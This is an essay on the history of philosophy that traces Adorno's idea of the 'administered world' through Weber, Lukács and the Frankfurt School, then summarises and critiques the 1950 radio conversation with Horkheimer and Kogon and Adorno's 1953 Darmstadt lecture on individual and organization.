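# Adorno's "administered world" and his 1953 lecture "Individuum und Organisation"

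## Where the idea came from, before 1950

The German social philosophers Theodor W. Adorno (1903–1969) and Max Horkheimer (1895–1973) used the term "administered world" (*verwaltete Welt*) for a society in which officials and managers administer the state, business, the professions and culture. People in such a society adapt to it inwardly, until they manage themselves much as an office manages its cases. Both men belonged to the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, the centre of what became known as the Frankfurt School. They discussed the idea on the radio with the writer Eugen Kogon in 1950, and Adorno took it up again in a 1953 lecture at Darmstadt, "Individuum und Organisation" (Individual and Organization).

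Both texts draw on older arguments from Max Weber's sociology, Marx's analysis of the commodity, and the Institute's years of American exile, when its members disagreed about what kind of economy had replaced the free market.

### Weber on bureaucracy and on ends

In the posthumous *Economy and Society*, Max Weber (1864–1920) described bureaucracy as a form of rule in which each office has a fixed area of responsibility, set by general rules, and higher offices supervise lower ones. Officials conduct business in writing, and the documents stay in the files when the person who wrote them leaves. Officials qualify by training, work full time for a salary, and own neither the post nor the equipment that goes with it. A tax office's decision should therefore depend on the rule and the facts of the case, not on who the official or the taxpayer is, and anyone who knows the rule can work out the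 result in advance.

Weber expected bureaucracy to spread because it works better than older kinds of administration, an advantage he compared to that of machines over handwork. Capitalist firms need predictable courts and taxes before they will invest for the long term, and large firms organize themselves internally in the same way. Mass democracy also favors bureaucracy, since treating citizens equally usually means treating them by rule. Once a bureaucracy exists, rulers and ruled both depend on it, and a revolution tends to replace the people at the top but keep the offices. The Argentine sociologist Ipar (2017), in *Las corrientes subterráneas de la Escuela de Frankfurt*, stresses the tragic side of Weber's account. Weber saw two modern gains, freedom from the pressure of nature and equality before the law, and he tied both to a growth of bureaucracy that could turn them into their opposites.

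Weber also distinguished kinds of action. People act with purposive rationality (*Zweckrationalität*) when they choose efficient means to given ends, weighing drawbacks and side effects. They act value-rationally when they do something because it is right in itself, whatever the consequences, like a pacifist who goes to prison rather than serve in the army. Weber did not believe science could settle which ultimate ends to pursue. An economist can tell a government how to reach a goal and what drawbacks to expect, but the government must still decide whether the goal is worth having. Administration fits this scheme because officials carry out purposes that others have set, and judging those purposes is not part of their job.

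### Reification

The second source of the idea is the first volume of Marx's *Capital* (1867). In a market economy, producers who never meet depend on one another through the prices of what they make. The price looks like a property of the goods and seems to rise and fall by itself, although it results only from the way people have organized their work. Marx called this the fetishism of commodities.

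In *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács built a general theory of reification, which means treating people, or relations between people, as things. Lukács had read Weber closely, and he found reification in the factory, the law court and the government office, wherever calculable procedures reduce a person to one more item to process. As Ipar reports the argument, people in capitalist society experience the reality they have made as though it were a foreign nature, and each of them can only exploit its laws for private advantage.

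Lukács thought there was a way out. Workers sell their own labour as a commodity, so a working class that understood the commodity would understand itself, and in doing so would already begin to change itself. Adorno still accepted the diagnosis but lost faith in this solution. In *Reflections on Class Theory*, written in 1942, Adorno (2003) argued that the division between exploiters and exploited was hardening while the exploited could no longer experience themselves as a class. He blamed "the total organization of society by big business". Capital had grown so large and concentrated that it seemed to be an institution expressing society as a whole, which hid its owners from view. Conformity then looked more rational to workers than solidarity. Adorno wrote that the classes themselves had by now adopted "the demotion of human beings to objects". He was thus already claiming, eight years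 before the radio conversation, that people adopt the treatment they receive.

### Had the state replaced the market?

Lukács had derived reification from market exchange. In the early 1940s the exiles at the Institute argued over whether governments were abolishing the market. If they were, the theory of reification needed a new foundation. Cook's *Adorno on late capitalism* gives a careful account of the dispute.

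Friedrich Pollock, an economist and close friend of Horkheimer, said that a new economic order had emerged, which he called state capitalism. He distinguished a totalitarian form, as in Nazi Germany, from a democratic one whose beginnings he saw in the American New Deal. In both, the state controlled wages and prices and used what remained of buying and selling, a "pseudo-market", to steer consumption. Firms still made profits, but often only by producing what fitted the general plan, so the desire for power replaced the desire for profit as the system's main motive. Pollock presented state capitalism as an ideal type in Weber's sense and admitted that it did not fit the facts at every point. He thought such an economy could overcome the problems that had wrecked its liberal predecessor, but he left open whether democracy could survive in it.

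Franz Neumann, a lawyer at the Institute, answered Pollock in *Behemoth*, his study of the Third Reich. He went through the German economy sector by sector and found that private property and private control of capital had survived under Hitler. The Nazis had no economic theory of their own. Neumann called the system "totalitarian monopoly capitalism", a private economy of monopolies regimented by a totalitarian state. He did concede a good deal to Pollock, accepting that possession of the state machinery had become the pivotal question and that big business could not make and keep its profits without totalitarian political power.

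Cook argues, against many historians of the Frankfurt School, that Adorno did not side with Pollock, and the evidence mostly supports her. Adorno complained to Horkheimer that Pollock's essay assumed, undialectically, that a society full of antagonisms could have an economy without any. When he and Horkheimer wrote about the Western democracies, they put economic powers first and never spoke of state capitalism. They came close to Pollock only on Nazi Germany, where they thought direct rule had replaced the market. As late as 1968, Adorno insisted that people were still "ruled and dominated by the economic process", though he granted that political control of the economy was growing.

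The disagreement between Pollock and Adorno affects what "administered" means. For Pollock, an administered world would essentially be one run by the state. Adorno thought that large corporations administer as much as government ministries do, and that people beyond the reach of planners are still subject to the market.

### *Dialectic of Enlightenment*

Horkheimer and Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in California during the war and dedicated it to Pollock. They circulated a small edition in 1944 and published the book in Amsterdam in 1947. By enlightenment they meant the whole advance of thought that aims to free people from fear, including the eighteenth-century movement. Its result, they wrote, was that "the wholly enlightened earth is radiant with triumphant calamity" (Horkheimer and Adorno, 2002). They wanted to know why humanity was sinking into a new barbarism just when it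 had the means to live decently.

In *Dialektik der Aufklärung*, Horkheimer and Adorno (1947) begin their answer with fear of nature. People who fear nature try to control it, and to control it they must treat different things as interchangeable. Someone who sacrifices a deer to the gods in place of a daughter has already begun to do this, which is why they say that myth is already enlightenment. Modern science goes much further and treats each particular thing as an instance of a general law. Whatever resists calculation and use becomes suspect. The first essay cites Francis Bacon, the English advocate of experimental science, in support of the conclusion on which the rest of the book depends, that people want to learn from nature how to use it to dominate both nature and human beings completely.

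*Dialectic of Enlightenment* gives two reasons why mastery of nature brings mastery of people with it. First, rising productivity creates the conditions for a juster world, but it also gives an enormous advantage to the groups who control the machinery. Second, people must control their own impulses before they can control the world. The book illustrates this with a scene from the *Odyssey*. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens and live, so he plugs his rowers' ears and has them tie him to the mast. He hears the song but cannot follow it, while the rowers hear nothing and keep rowing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor W. Adorno*, the book takes the scene to show that civilization is a history of renunciation, and that people who cut themselves off from nature in themselves also lose sight of what they were preserving themselves for. The result is "the enthronement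 of the means as the end".

The first of these two reasons is a claim about who controls technology, which historians and economists can test. The second is weaker because it rests on reading a Homeric hero as the prototype of the modern bourgeois, which is suggestive but proves little about how reason developed.

Horkheimer called reason in this reduced state instrumental reason, meaning reason that finds means and no longer judges ends. The concept is close to Weber's purposive rationality, but the two men judged it differently. Weber thought it intellectually honest to admit that science cannot choose our ends for us. Horkheimer saw a loss in the same admission, because he thought a society that reasons only about means will serve any end set by those in power. Neither he nor Adorno concluded that people should reason less. They said they had no doubt that freedom in society depends on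 enlightened thinking, though they admitted they were assuming this without proof, and they hoped their criticism would prepare a better concept of enlightenment.

The 1944 preface already contains much of what Horkheimer and Adorno would later say about administration. Individuals vanish before the apparatus they serve, they write, yet it provides for them better than ever before. As people receive more goods, the masses become more powerless and easier to steer. This goes beyond the usual complaint about poverty or oppression because it counts comfort among the causes of dependence. The preface also describes censorship in the culture business, which operates partly from outside and partly within people themselves. Before a text reaches the public, readers, publishers, adapters and ghost writers rework it more thoroughly than any censor would, unless the author has foreseen their objections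 and already made the changes.

### The phrase and its uncertain origin

The words "administered world" occur twice in the preface that Horkheimer and Adorno added in April 1969, a few months before Adorno's death, but not in the prefaces of 1944 and 1947. They first say that even during the war they had not underestimated what the transition to the administered world implied. They then say that the task now is to preserve and spread freedom, and to avoid hastening, however indirectly, "the advance toward the administered world". Both sentences describe a movement that is still under way. They wrote that the development toward total integration had been interrupted but had not ended. They also declined to stand by everything in the original text, arguing that truth has a historical core and the situation had changed.

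A preface written in 1969 is weak evidence of the vocabulary used in 1944. Cook attributes the phrase "totally administered world" to the book itself, but gives no page. The earliest firm date is that of the broadcast of 4 September 1950. It survives on tape, and *El mundo administrado o la crisis del individuo* (Horkheimer, Adorno and Kogon, 2023) makes it available in Spanish. Kogon uses the phrase in his opening sentence without explaining it or crediting anyone, so the three had probably already been using it among themselves before the broadcast. It remains uncertain who coined the term and when.

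### Adorno's return to Frankfurt

Adorno lost his post at Frankfurt University when the Nazis expelled Jewish and left-wing teachers. He left Germany in 1934 and lived in Oxford, New York and southern California. He came back in the autumn of 1949 to take over a course on the theory of society from Horkheimer, who was still wary of returning. *「諸関係の脱人間化」と「人間の形成」*, a Japanese study of these years by Omote (表), draws on the diary Adorno kept of the journey. He was impressed by his students' seriousness but alarmed by the gaps in their education. Of the thirty or so who came to his seminar on Aristotle, only two knew anything of the *Politics*. The townspeople struck him as servile, over-eager and always ready to blame somebody else.

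Adorno's first book to appear in Germany after the war, *Philosophie der neuen Musik*, came out in 1949. He meant it as an extended excursus to *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. The Institute reopened in November 1951. By then Adorno was doing empirical social research as well as philosophy, and he was more hopeful about it than his reputation suggests. According to Omote, he told students at Marburg in February 1951 that sociology should make people aware once more that the alien world confronting them is a human one. He argued that human beings made the mechanisms that work over people's heads and can change them. Lukács had given the working class much the same task that Adorno gave sociology.

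Most West Germans who encountered Adorno heard him speak, on the radio or in person. Schwarz (2011), in *„Er redet leicht, schreibt schwer“*, counts almost 300 radio contributions and more than 300 appearances before live audiences in the 1950s and 1960s, so he could be heard somewhere nearly every week. A broadcast could reach tens of thousands of people, at times perhaps hundreds of thousands, and station editors complained in letters about an "Adorno flood". He spoke to adult education classes, church academies and learned societies. Schwarz (2025), in *I will leave that to you for further thought*, records that he also took part eight times between 1954 and 1962 in a training course for civil servants in the state of Hesse, where his listeners' openness sometimes surprised him. His West German radio work began on 18 April 1950, when Hessischer Rundfunk, the public station in Frankfurt,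 broadcast his talk on the resurrection of culture in Germany. Less than five months later, the same station broadcast the conversation with Kogon.

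## The 1950 radio conversation with Horkheimer and Kogon

The conversation of September 1950 was first published in 1989, in volume 13 of Horkheimer's collected works, as "Die verwaltete Welt oder: Die Krise des Individuums" (The Administered World, or: The Crisis of the Individual). According to the editor's note in Horkheimer and colleagues, the editor transcribed it from the tape for that volume. Round-table discussions were still new to West German radio, and Rathjen (2021) dates the first ones to about 1950. Schwarz finds that some of Adorno's radio conversations from the 1950s sound staged. In this one, the speakers interrupt and misunderstand each other, and near the end Kogon flatly contradicts Adorno.

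Eugen Kogon (1903–1987) was probably better known to the listeners than either philosopher. Beismann (2020), in *Eugen Kogon in der frühen Bundesrepublik*, traces his career from its undemocratic beginnings. As a Catholic journalist in Vienna in the late 1920s, Kogon rejected political parties and wanted a corporative state, in which people would belong to ranked occupational estates and put their own interests second to their role in the whole. He hoped that Catholics could use the Nazis to create such a state, but gave up that hope by the summer of 1934 at the latest. The Gestapo arrested him in March 1938 and a year later sent him to Buchenwald, where he was prisoner 9093. He survived as clerk to an SS doctor, who got Kogon's deportation postponed by declaring his work important to the war.

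After escaping from the camp in a crate, Kogon led a group of former prisoners who wrote a 400-page report on it for the American army. He turned the report into a book, *Der SS-Staat* (1946), which has sold more than half a million copies. He had once wanted to fit individuals into an order directed from above, and had since suffered under such an order as few people had. By 1950 he was a democrat and a Christian socialist, and he edited the monthly *Frankfurter Hefte* with Walter Dirks.

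He opened the programme by complaining that he should have been somewhere else half an hour earlier and that Horkheimer had to leave for Bad Nauheim in fifteen minutes. He proposed to talk as if he had time, hoping that the "as if" would become real. For him, the actual subject of the conversation was whether people can adopt a freer attitude and make a new reality out of it. The three men were still disagreeing about this when the programme ended.

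### Administering oneself

Adorno began by saying that novels, old and new, now seemed partly false to him, because novelists describe their characters as though what they do still depended on who they are. In his view, most people had long since become mere functions in a vast social machine. He quoted the nineteenth-century Austrian writer Ferdinand Kürnberger, "life does not live", a line he used again the next year as a motto in his book *Minima Moralia*. He thought the whole of life was turning into a system of administration, controlled from above.

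Horkheimer agreed that people live a life that society has laid out for them, and he found this in every class. But he thought they still make their own history without knowing it, and still make decisions, although they decide to take part. In his view, they are caught in administration but do not have to be. Kogon was at first the gloomier of the two. He said that we can inwardly say yes or no to what happens around us, but usually nothing follows from it, and a freedom that never has any effect slowly withers.

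Adorno then tried to describe how outer and inner developments fit together. He spoke of a pre-established harmony, Leibniz's term for the way mind and body correspond without acting on each other. Kogon objected to the word "harmony", and Adorno spoke instead of a fatal entanglement. He argued that socialization had grown, meaning that every part of a person's life had come to depend more on society as a whole. He did not claim that people suffer more than they used to, and he allowed that they may have been under just as much pressure in earlier ages. But a medieval peasant, however poor and oppressed, might spend much of the year out of his lord's sight (the example is not Adorno's). Modern people have fewer and fewer places out of sight, so they have to adapt, and they come to do to themselves what offices do to them from outside. Each person becomes, so to speak, an administrative official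 in charge of himself. One might think of a job applicant who goes through his own past as if it were a personnel file and drops whatever would look odd.

This is why Adorno cared less than Weber about the growth of the apparatus. Many ages have had bureaucracies, he said, but it was new for people themselves to become objects of administration. They had kept the traits that the age of competition taught them, such as efficiency, quick reactions, and hardness towards others and themselves. They had lost whatever got in the way, above all passion. Nobody loved like Madame Bovary or Anna Karenina any more, he said, and Horkheimer added that people who fall violently in love go to a psychoanalyst and no longer die of it. Even a settled character, which a person carries over from the past and keeps for the future, had become a burden. Adorno described a "satanic" dialectic in which people adapt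 in order to preserve themselves, and in adapting lose the self they wanted to preserve. This is the same argument as the one about Odysseus and the Sirens, applied to modern administration.

The description is sharp, but Adorno offered very little evidence for it. He compared living people with characters in nineteenth-century fiction, and Flaubert and Tolstoy did not choose their heroines for being typical.

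Later in the conversation, Adorno said that the new type of person combines two qualities that seem to exclude each other, rigidity and mobility. He is rigid because he has no spontaneity left and experiences himself as a thing. He is also mobile because he must be ready to function anywhere at any moment, and he can escape unemployment only by showing that readiness constantly. Like a screw, he can be fitted into many places without changing. By unemployment Adorno meant the general threat of not being needed, not just the loss of a factory job to a machine.

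### Rational management of an irrational result

Kogon said that Europeans had won their freedom over two thousand years and were now in danger of losing it. Horkheimer doubted that they had ever won it. He granted that in the age of small entrepreneurs a fairly small class developed more individual freedom than most people have now, but he saw no point in wishing that age back, because it had produced the present one. The strongest firms used their freedom to combine into large corporations, which were largely responsible for the administered world. Governments administer, he said, but so do all branches of business and the professions, including journalism and even science.

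Kogon described the same development from the side of the state. Economic freedom, he said, had caused such hardship in the nineteenth century that governments had to expand to hold society together like a clamp. He concluded that administration is necessary and not bad in itself, and that what matters is whether it fits a varied society or encloses it like an iron maiden, the torture device that stabs whoever is shut inside.

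Adorno used this to clarify that he objected to the rationalizing of something irrational, not to rationality itself or to planning that spares people the suffering caused by blind economic forces. In the liberal economy of the nineteenth century, nobody planned who would end up owning what or who would depend on whom. That outcome now stands as a fixed condition, and intelligent planners work to keep it stable and to help people fit into it as smoothly as possible. A labour exchange may illustrate this, though the example is not Adorno's. Nobody decides which trades a slump will destroy. The exchange then carefully sorts, retrains and pays the unemployed, but the causes of the slump lie outside its remit.

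Kogon asked Adorno whether he meant that people still claim freedom although it has disappeared. Adorno answered that freedom had become a pretext for dominating people more effectively. But his main point was that the planning society contains all the elements of planlessness, since its plans serve particular interest groups and not people in general. Horkheimer's term "instrumental reason" describes much the same problem, to which Adorno added a historical account of where the unexamined ends come from. On Adorno's argument, how well an office works matters less to a critic than which conditions it takes for granted and who gains from them.

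Horkheimer thought that competition had survived under administration but changed its form. Firms competed less and individuals more, perhaps more fiercely than ever, for posts and promotions. The same happened in the communist East, where political opinions served as pretexts in fights between cliques. Kogon added that many Western businessmen praised free competition but in practice eliminated it through planning. He thought the process was basically the same in East and West, except that the East used terror, and losers there could forfeit their lives as well as their positions. He saw some hypocrisy in the West and rather welcomed it, because people who pretend to honour freedom still have some conscience.

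Neither philosopher objected to the comparison, though Horkheimer remarked that people have less to fear where there is no terror. The three men should have discussed that remark at greater length, because if one system kills those who lose and the other passes them over for promotion, calling both "administered" explains little of the difference between them.

### Psychoanalysis and the man in the manhole

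Horkheimer thought that people also turned to experts to learn how to administer themselves. They went to psychoanalysts, or read psychologists' advice in the newspaper, to learn how to enjoy life and be fit for work, which under present conditions meant adjusting to things as they were. The patient treated himself as an object to be managed. Adorno said that psychoanalysis had declined. It had once tried to free people, at least inwardly, by making them conscious of their repressed drives. Its popular versions now spared patients the pain of self-reflection and made them comfortable under the general pressure, as potential employees of one gigantic firm.

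Kogon granted that adjustment was the aim, but he thought many patients were desperately trying to get out of the net. Horkheimer also defended the original theory, arguing that Freud's work had shown that children acquire a conscience only if they learn values from someone they love, in a protected childhood. He feared that economic conditions were dissolving the families in which this could happen.

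Adorno thought that psychoanalysis, which seems to be concerned with what is most individual in a person, only brought that part under control too. He saw this as an example of pseudo-individualization, the practice of making standardized people or goods appear unique. He had used the term in 1941 for hit songs, which follow one pattern and differ in small details. On the radio he explained it with a cartoon from *The New Yorker* that shows a manhole in a street with a sign beside it reading "Mr. Smith", like the name-plates on officials' counters. A visitor asks the man working in the sewer whether Mr. Smith is at home. Adorno said that the more completely society makes use of people, the more it wants them to believe that they are very special human beings with names of their own. Anyone who hopes to escape the administered world, he said, must first stop falling for this swindle.

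Horkheimer extended the point to consumer goods. He said advertisers present each product as entirely new and made for you personally, while the manufacturer makes sure it does not differ too much from the others, since otherwise nobody would buy it. Kogon replied that truly individual goods still existed, though only for people with money.

### Was the authority-bound person becoming more common?

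Horkheimer made one claim that research could check, that more and more people submit to authority and have taken administration into their own psychology. He said that he and Adorno had investigated this in America and that a large body of material had confirmed it. He described these people as thinking in stereotypes and sorting everyone by rank, party, nation and race. They see their own group as all good and every other group as all bad. Because their will is weak, they feel strong only as members of something strong. Adorno compared them to an official who looks at people only to see whether he can use them.

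Horkheimer was referring to the research behind *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), by Adorno and the psychologists Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and Nevitt Sanford. Samelson (1986), in *Authoritarianism from Berlin to Berkeley*, traces the research question back to about 1930, when Wilhelm Reich combined Freud and Marx to explain political developments in Germany. Erich Fromm pursued it in a questionnaire study of German workers, and the Institute's later work merged with research at Berkeley.

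The Berkeley team gave questionnaires to about two thousand people, most of them in California. Respondents rated their agreement with statements on four scales, which covered antisemitism, hostility to outside groups in general, political and economic conservatism, and an underlying openness to fascist ideas (the F scale). The researchers converted the answers to a range from 1 to 7 and averaged them, so two people could get the same score by agreeing with different statements. They then chose high and low scorers for long interviews. Quality Research International points out that the study compared people with anti-democratic tendencies to people without them and did not measure the population as a whole. Adorno and his colleagues acknowledged this, describing their study as intensive rather than extensive and writing that the subject deserved a sample like those of nationwide opinion polls.

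With this design, the Berkeley team could show which attitudes go together, for instance that people who dislike one minority tend to dislike others, but not that the number of such people was rising. To show a rise, someone would have to put the same questions to comparable samples in different years. Comparing older with younger respondents in a single survey would not be enough, because people may change their views as they age. Fromm's study could not supply the earlier measurement, since his subjects were workers in another country. The Berkeley team also lacked a representative sample, so they could not say what share of Americans belonged to the type at the time.

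Horkheimer nevertheless relied on the finding when Kogon said that Horkheimer underrated the possibility of change. He replied that as a scientist he had to examine whether the authority-bound type was increasing, and that unfortunately it was. He added that the history of recent decades taught the same thing, but that history does not clearly show an increase. Hitler's success proved that a great many Germans would follow such a leader, but such people may have been just as common a generation earlier, with nobody to mobilize them.

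*The Authoritarian Personality* contains some support for Kogon. In his chapter on types, Adorno described a "manipulative" person who divides the world into administrative fields and treats people as things to handle, which is very close to what he said on the radio. But in the book this is one of several types, which also include a "genuine liberal" with a strong sense of independence, whereas on the radio Adorno nearly treated the manipulative type as typical of the age.

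### Kogon's objections

Kogon believed that something of God survives in every person, including the freedom to choose good or evil, and that the man in the manhole can therefore climb out. He said he knew this from daily experience as well as from theology. Adorno granted that there was some truth in this but distrusted the people who like to say it. He recalled an exceptionally shrewd businessman who had opened an essay with a line from Dostoevsky about the divine spark in every creature, but who seemed to have trouble believing in it himself. Adorno thought the mechanisms of adaptation now form so early and so deeply that people are practically born into the administered world.

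Kogon then asked the listeners whether they did not recognize the danger in their own lives, in the way they sorted neighbours into friends and enemies, and whether they did not also feel that things could be different if they wanted. Adorno replied sharply that whoever appeals to what is still good in the world risks helping to preserve the world as it is. He said that a real will to get out requires people to say how things are, without consolation, and that anyone who answers something so serious with "yes, but" is already defending it, even if unconsciously. Horkheimer agreed, saying that the administered world constantly proclaims happiness, freedom and progress, and that telling people they have every opportunity to do good is part of how it manipulates them. He asked whether experiencing the negative as negative might not already be a way of realizing the good.

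This argument concerns the effects of a statement and leaves open whether it is true. Adorno more or less admitted this, since he called it correct in itself that a person can still be good and escape administration. A one-sided picture also has effects, because listeners who hear only that they are screws may conclude that trying is pointless.

Adorno's better argument was that even if countless individuals lived with complete integrity, nothing decisive would change, because anonymous processes run their course regardless of what individuals do. Kogon immediately denied this. Adorno continued that people would have to go beyond personal conduct to an objective practice. In doing so, he said, they must give the devil of the administered world their little finger, because they can fight reification only with means that are themselves in some sense thing-like. A trade union, for example, needs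 officers, membership files and discipline. Adorno called this a terrible dilemma and said the three of them could not solve it.

Kogon found the alternative too radical. He said there are normal means, since administration is necessary but not immovable. Adorno replied that the administration of things is necessary and that of people is not, a distinction familiar from Friedrich Engels, who had expected the administration of things to replace government over persons. Kogon pointed out that things lie between people, so whoever organizes the things also affects the people. A housing office, for example, manages flats but also decides who lives where. He therefore proposed a different test, that an administrator must not treat or use the person as an object. He was convinced that inner decisions pass into outer reality every day. If enough people make them and use the means that a democracy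 under law gives them, they can change that reality, though no one fully controls how.

Adorno said nothing more in the programme, so he left the point about democracy unanswered. This was a serious omission, because his dilemma does not settle whether voters, courts and newspapers, which are themselves organized means, can correct an administration or only become part of it.

Horkheimer spoke next and pointed out some benefits of the administered world. The loss of experience they had all been lamenting, he said, came with the spread of consumer goods and an ease of living that earlier generations could not have imagined. Technology removes many sources of experience and, with them, many sources of suffering. Clean streets and hygiene make people more alike, but he did not think one could refuse to have clean streets. All this might eventually create the conditions for people to realize,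 far more fully than in 1950, the potential Kogon had spoken of.

Kogon, who had the last word, called the achievements of civilization wonderful and what people had sacrificed for them scandalous. He wanted to keep the achievements without the sacrifices. He saw more possibilities, in families and even in offices, than the conversation had brought out. If the good were not still active in people, he said, he did not know why anyone should bother to make them conscious of their situation.

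## The 1953 Darmstadt lecture on individual and organization

In 1953 Adorno returned to the subject, this time in a prepared lecture at the Darmstädter Gespräch (Darmstadt Conversation), a public forum that the city of Darmstadt had run since 1950. At the 1950 meeting, to judge by a participant's report, *Darmstädter Gespräch 1950*, defenders and opponents of modern art could not even agree on what art is for. The 1951 meeting, on architecture, lasted three days, and its speakers included the philosophers Martin Heidegger and José Ortega y Gasset.

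The reprinted proceedings of that meeting, *Mensch und Raum* (1991), begin with the forum's five principles. Speakers were to address the general public rather than fellow specialists, and to set ideas against each other rather than persons. They did not have to reach a decision or solution, and the organizers would be satisfied if a new idea got a hearing. In 1951 one of the forum's founders, the city treasurer Gustav Feick, called administration a greater or lesser evil that people unfortunately needed more than ever. He added that a city government could do little more for culture than help, unless it wanted to sink into running culture as an administrative business.

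The theme for 1953 was "Individual and Organization", and Adorno gave the opening lecture. The economist Fritz Neumark edited the conference volume, published in 1954. Rolf Tiedemann reprinted the lecture in Adorno's *Soziologische Schriften I* (1972), volume 8 of the collected works, and Adorno's *Société : Intégration, Désintégration* (2011) includes a complete French translation.

Adorno warned his listeners that he would not give them the comfortable feeling that everyone agreed. He assumed that organization made them uneasy and said he knew all the reasons why, but he distrusted the usual protest against organization in the name of "man". He said the Nazis' appeals to instinct, origins and genius had only strengthened a dehumanized apparatus. He recalled an architect's joke about a house with a cosy stork's nest on the roof and an air-raid shelter underneath.

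### What counts as an organization

Adorno refused to define organization in advance, because a definition might exclude parts of the subject. He also thought that one can understand a modern organization only from its place in society as a whole. According to Omote (表), he had given students at Marburg an example two years earlier, while taking part in a community study of Darmstadt. He told them that whether the people of a town need a particular court to settle their disputes depends on how the prevailing culture has already formed them, not on how that court works.

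Adorno provisionally describes an organization as an association that people consciously create and direct for a purpose. This distinguishes it from a family or a tribe, which seems to have grown naturally, and from the course of society as a whole, which nobody plans. Its essential feature is Weber's purposive rationality, and its design hardly depends on what its members are like as people.

Adorno said that the word "organization" recalls organs, or tools. Members belong to an organization as tools for its purpose, not for their own sake. That purpose benefits them only indirectly, so the organization is a tool for them too. A man in a shoe factory, for instance, makes shoes for strangers in return for a wage that pays his rent, and the arrangement works even if he and his employer don't care about each other. Adorno traced the rigidity, coldness and even brutality of organizations to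 this indirectness, which he identified with what German philosophers had called alienation and reification.

Ferraretto, in *La societá del paradosso e il paradosso della societá*, takes the purpose of organization to be the individual's self-preservation. This is too narrow, because in the lecture Adorno speaks of collective self-preservation and the mastery of nature, which an organization may serve while using up some of its members. She also applies some of what he says about organization to society in general, which blurs his distinction between an association that people direct and a social process that nobody directs.

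Adorno counted the possibility of exclusion as part of the concept of organization. Totalitarian organizations claim to take in everybody, yet they regularly shut out arbitrarily chosen groups. He found a weaker form of the same arbitrariness in ordinary, neutral-looking organizations, where the group's opinion affects who has to go. He blamed the terrors of the administered world far more on this arbitrariness than on the rationality people usually complain about. It follows from his account that organizations can exclude people, but not that they must do so arbitrarily. A chess club has non-members, but it can exclude people on published grounds and let them appeal.

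Adorno pointed out that the account also fits the Roman administration and the feudal hierarchy of the Middle Ages, but he thought that only modern technology had allowed organization to reach into everything. He asked his audience to imagine people in one of the highly organized Egyptian kingdoms discussing the threat that organization posed to man. He said the idea was grotesque because people cannot have that conversation until they have formed an idea of individual freedom.

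### How a means becomes an end in itself

Within a few sentences, Adorno moved from describing organization as a tool to describing it as an end in itself, and some of his reasons for the steps are much weaker than others.

Adorno began with growth, and credited Weber with having shown that every organization has an impulse to expand. Weber's main reason, the technical superiority of bureaucracy, explains why more and more areas of life come under offices, but not why a particular office should grow beyond what its task requires. Adorno added that organizations absorb one new sector after another only for the sake of smooth functioning, and "probably" also extend their own power.

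Adorno said almost nothing about self-preservation, although his argument needs it. Organizations have no desires, but his description of one that "devours" whatever is within reach makes it sound like an animal with an appetite. If an organization outlives its usefulness, some people must have wanted to keep it going and been able to do so, and Adorno did not say who they were or what they gained.

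Adorno did have an argument for the loss of the original purpose. An organization is by definition a tool, distinct from its goal. The people who run it attend to how well it works and rarely ask what it is for in society as a whole, so it can stop serving its goal without anyone noticing. This shows that an organization can become an end in itself, but Adorno simply asserted that modern organizations have done so and gave no example.

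Adorno also said that as an organization grows, the system of tools increasingly *appears* to be the thing that matters. The word "appears" makes this compatible with his later claim in the lecture that growing organization follows particular interests, however well disguised. An organization can look like an end in itself to its clerks while secretly serving somebody's interest. But then a critic has to find out in each case whose interest it serves. As a shortcut, Adorno suggested inferring from an organization's brutality that it serves interests other than those of its members. This is unreliable, since overworked or badly trained staff can be brutal without benefiting anyone.

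### Too much organization and too little

Most of the lecture examines two common opinions, that the spread of organization is inevitable and that it threatens man.

Adorno agreed that people cannot survive without organization, and that without it they could never have built the simplest footbridge or kept a campfire alive. But this does not make every existing organization necessary. People made organizations for people, and the need for any one of them depends on whether it does what justifies its existence. He thought organization looks like fate because no single person can stop it or change its direction.

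Adorno therefore did not blame organization as such. He said that it is neither good nor bad, and that its right to exist depends on what it serves. In his view, the danger comes mainly from irrational ends, which human beings have set and could in principle change. He even claimed that the fear of organization arises from a lack of it, citing the threat of a war that would destroy everything and people's knowledge that they might lose their livelihood. Presumably he meant that governments had not organized peace or economic security, however thoroughly they had organized armies and labour exchanges. On the radio he had called the same condition the rational management of something irrational.

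This led him to defend bureaucrats as scapegoats of the administered world, a surprising position for one of its critics. He said the public now despised them as it had once despised middlemen and other supposedly unproductive trades. People who receive less help from an office than they hoped for blame the official for following routine. Their complaint is often fair, given how well society could by now satisfy people's needs. But the same routine also protects them from whim, chance and favouritism, as Weber would have agreed. Adorno argued that anger at the official distracts people from the concentration of economic and social power that makes such offices necessary.

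### Replaceable people

Adorno objected to the word "man" in the claim that organization threatens man. He called it the emptiest description of human beings, because it leaves out everything that history has made of them. He was attacking Heidegger, who had spoken at the same forum two years earlier. Heidegger described anxiety and "thrownness", the condition of finding oneself in a world one did not choose, as basic features of human existence. Adorno thought they were scars left by a particular kind of society. He argued that people feel thrown because they have learned to expect control over their own lives and then find that the machinery of society can crush them at any time.

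Adorno also said that the individual, in the sense we still use, goes back hardly further than Montaigne or Hamlet, or at most to the early Italian Renaissance. In his account, the free market needed entrepreneurs and free wage labourers, and it produced self-reliant, provident and dutiful people with a strict conscience to fill those roles. Large corporations were now displacing that market and forming a different kind of person. Society, which had once rewarded individuality, now treated it as suspicious, or at best as a private luxury.

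Adorno attributed people's replaceability to the division of labour. Mass production breaks work into operations so simple and so alike that a specialist in one branch could just as well specialize in another. People also learn to handle any kind of apparatus. He mentioned the French sociologist Georges Friedmann, who studied industrial work. The French translators think he meant *Le Travail en miettes*, but that book came out in 1956, so he more likely meant Friedmann's earlier work.

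Adorno also saw a decisive potential for progress in this interchangeability, because people who know that they could do one another's jobs no longer believe that nature or training entitles some of them to command the rest. So far, he said, it had made people disenchanted but not enlightened. They were shrewd in practical matters but alarmingly ready to give up thinking for themselves. They had also come to see themselves as tools, which he had described on the radio as being an official in charge of oneself.

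Adorno also said that each person feels like a superfluous cog. Being superfluous is different from being replaceable: a worker is replaceable if someone else could do his job, and superfluous if nobody needs him at all. In another text, which Ferraretto quotes, Adorno moves directly from the fact that anyone can replace anyone to the feeling that each of us is superfluous to the whole. But replaceable people are not always superfluous. By the end of 1955, West Germany was so short of labour in some trades that its government signed an agreement to recruit workers from Italy. Many were recruited for jobs that took little time to learn, so they were replaceable but still needed. Such workers might still feel superfluous, because an employer who can easily find a substitute does not need them in particular, but Adorno offered no evidence of how many people felt this way.

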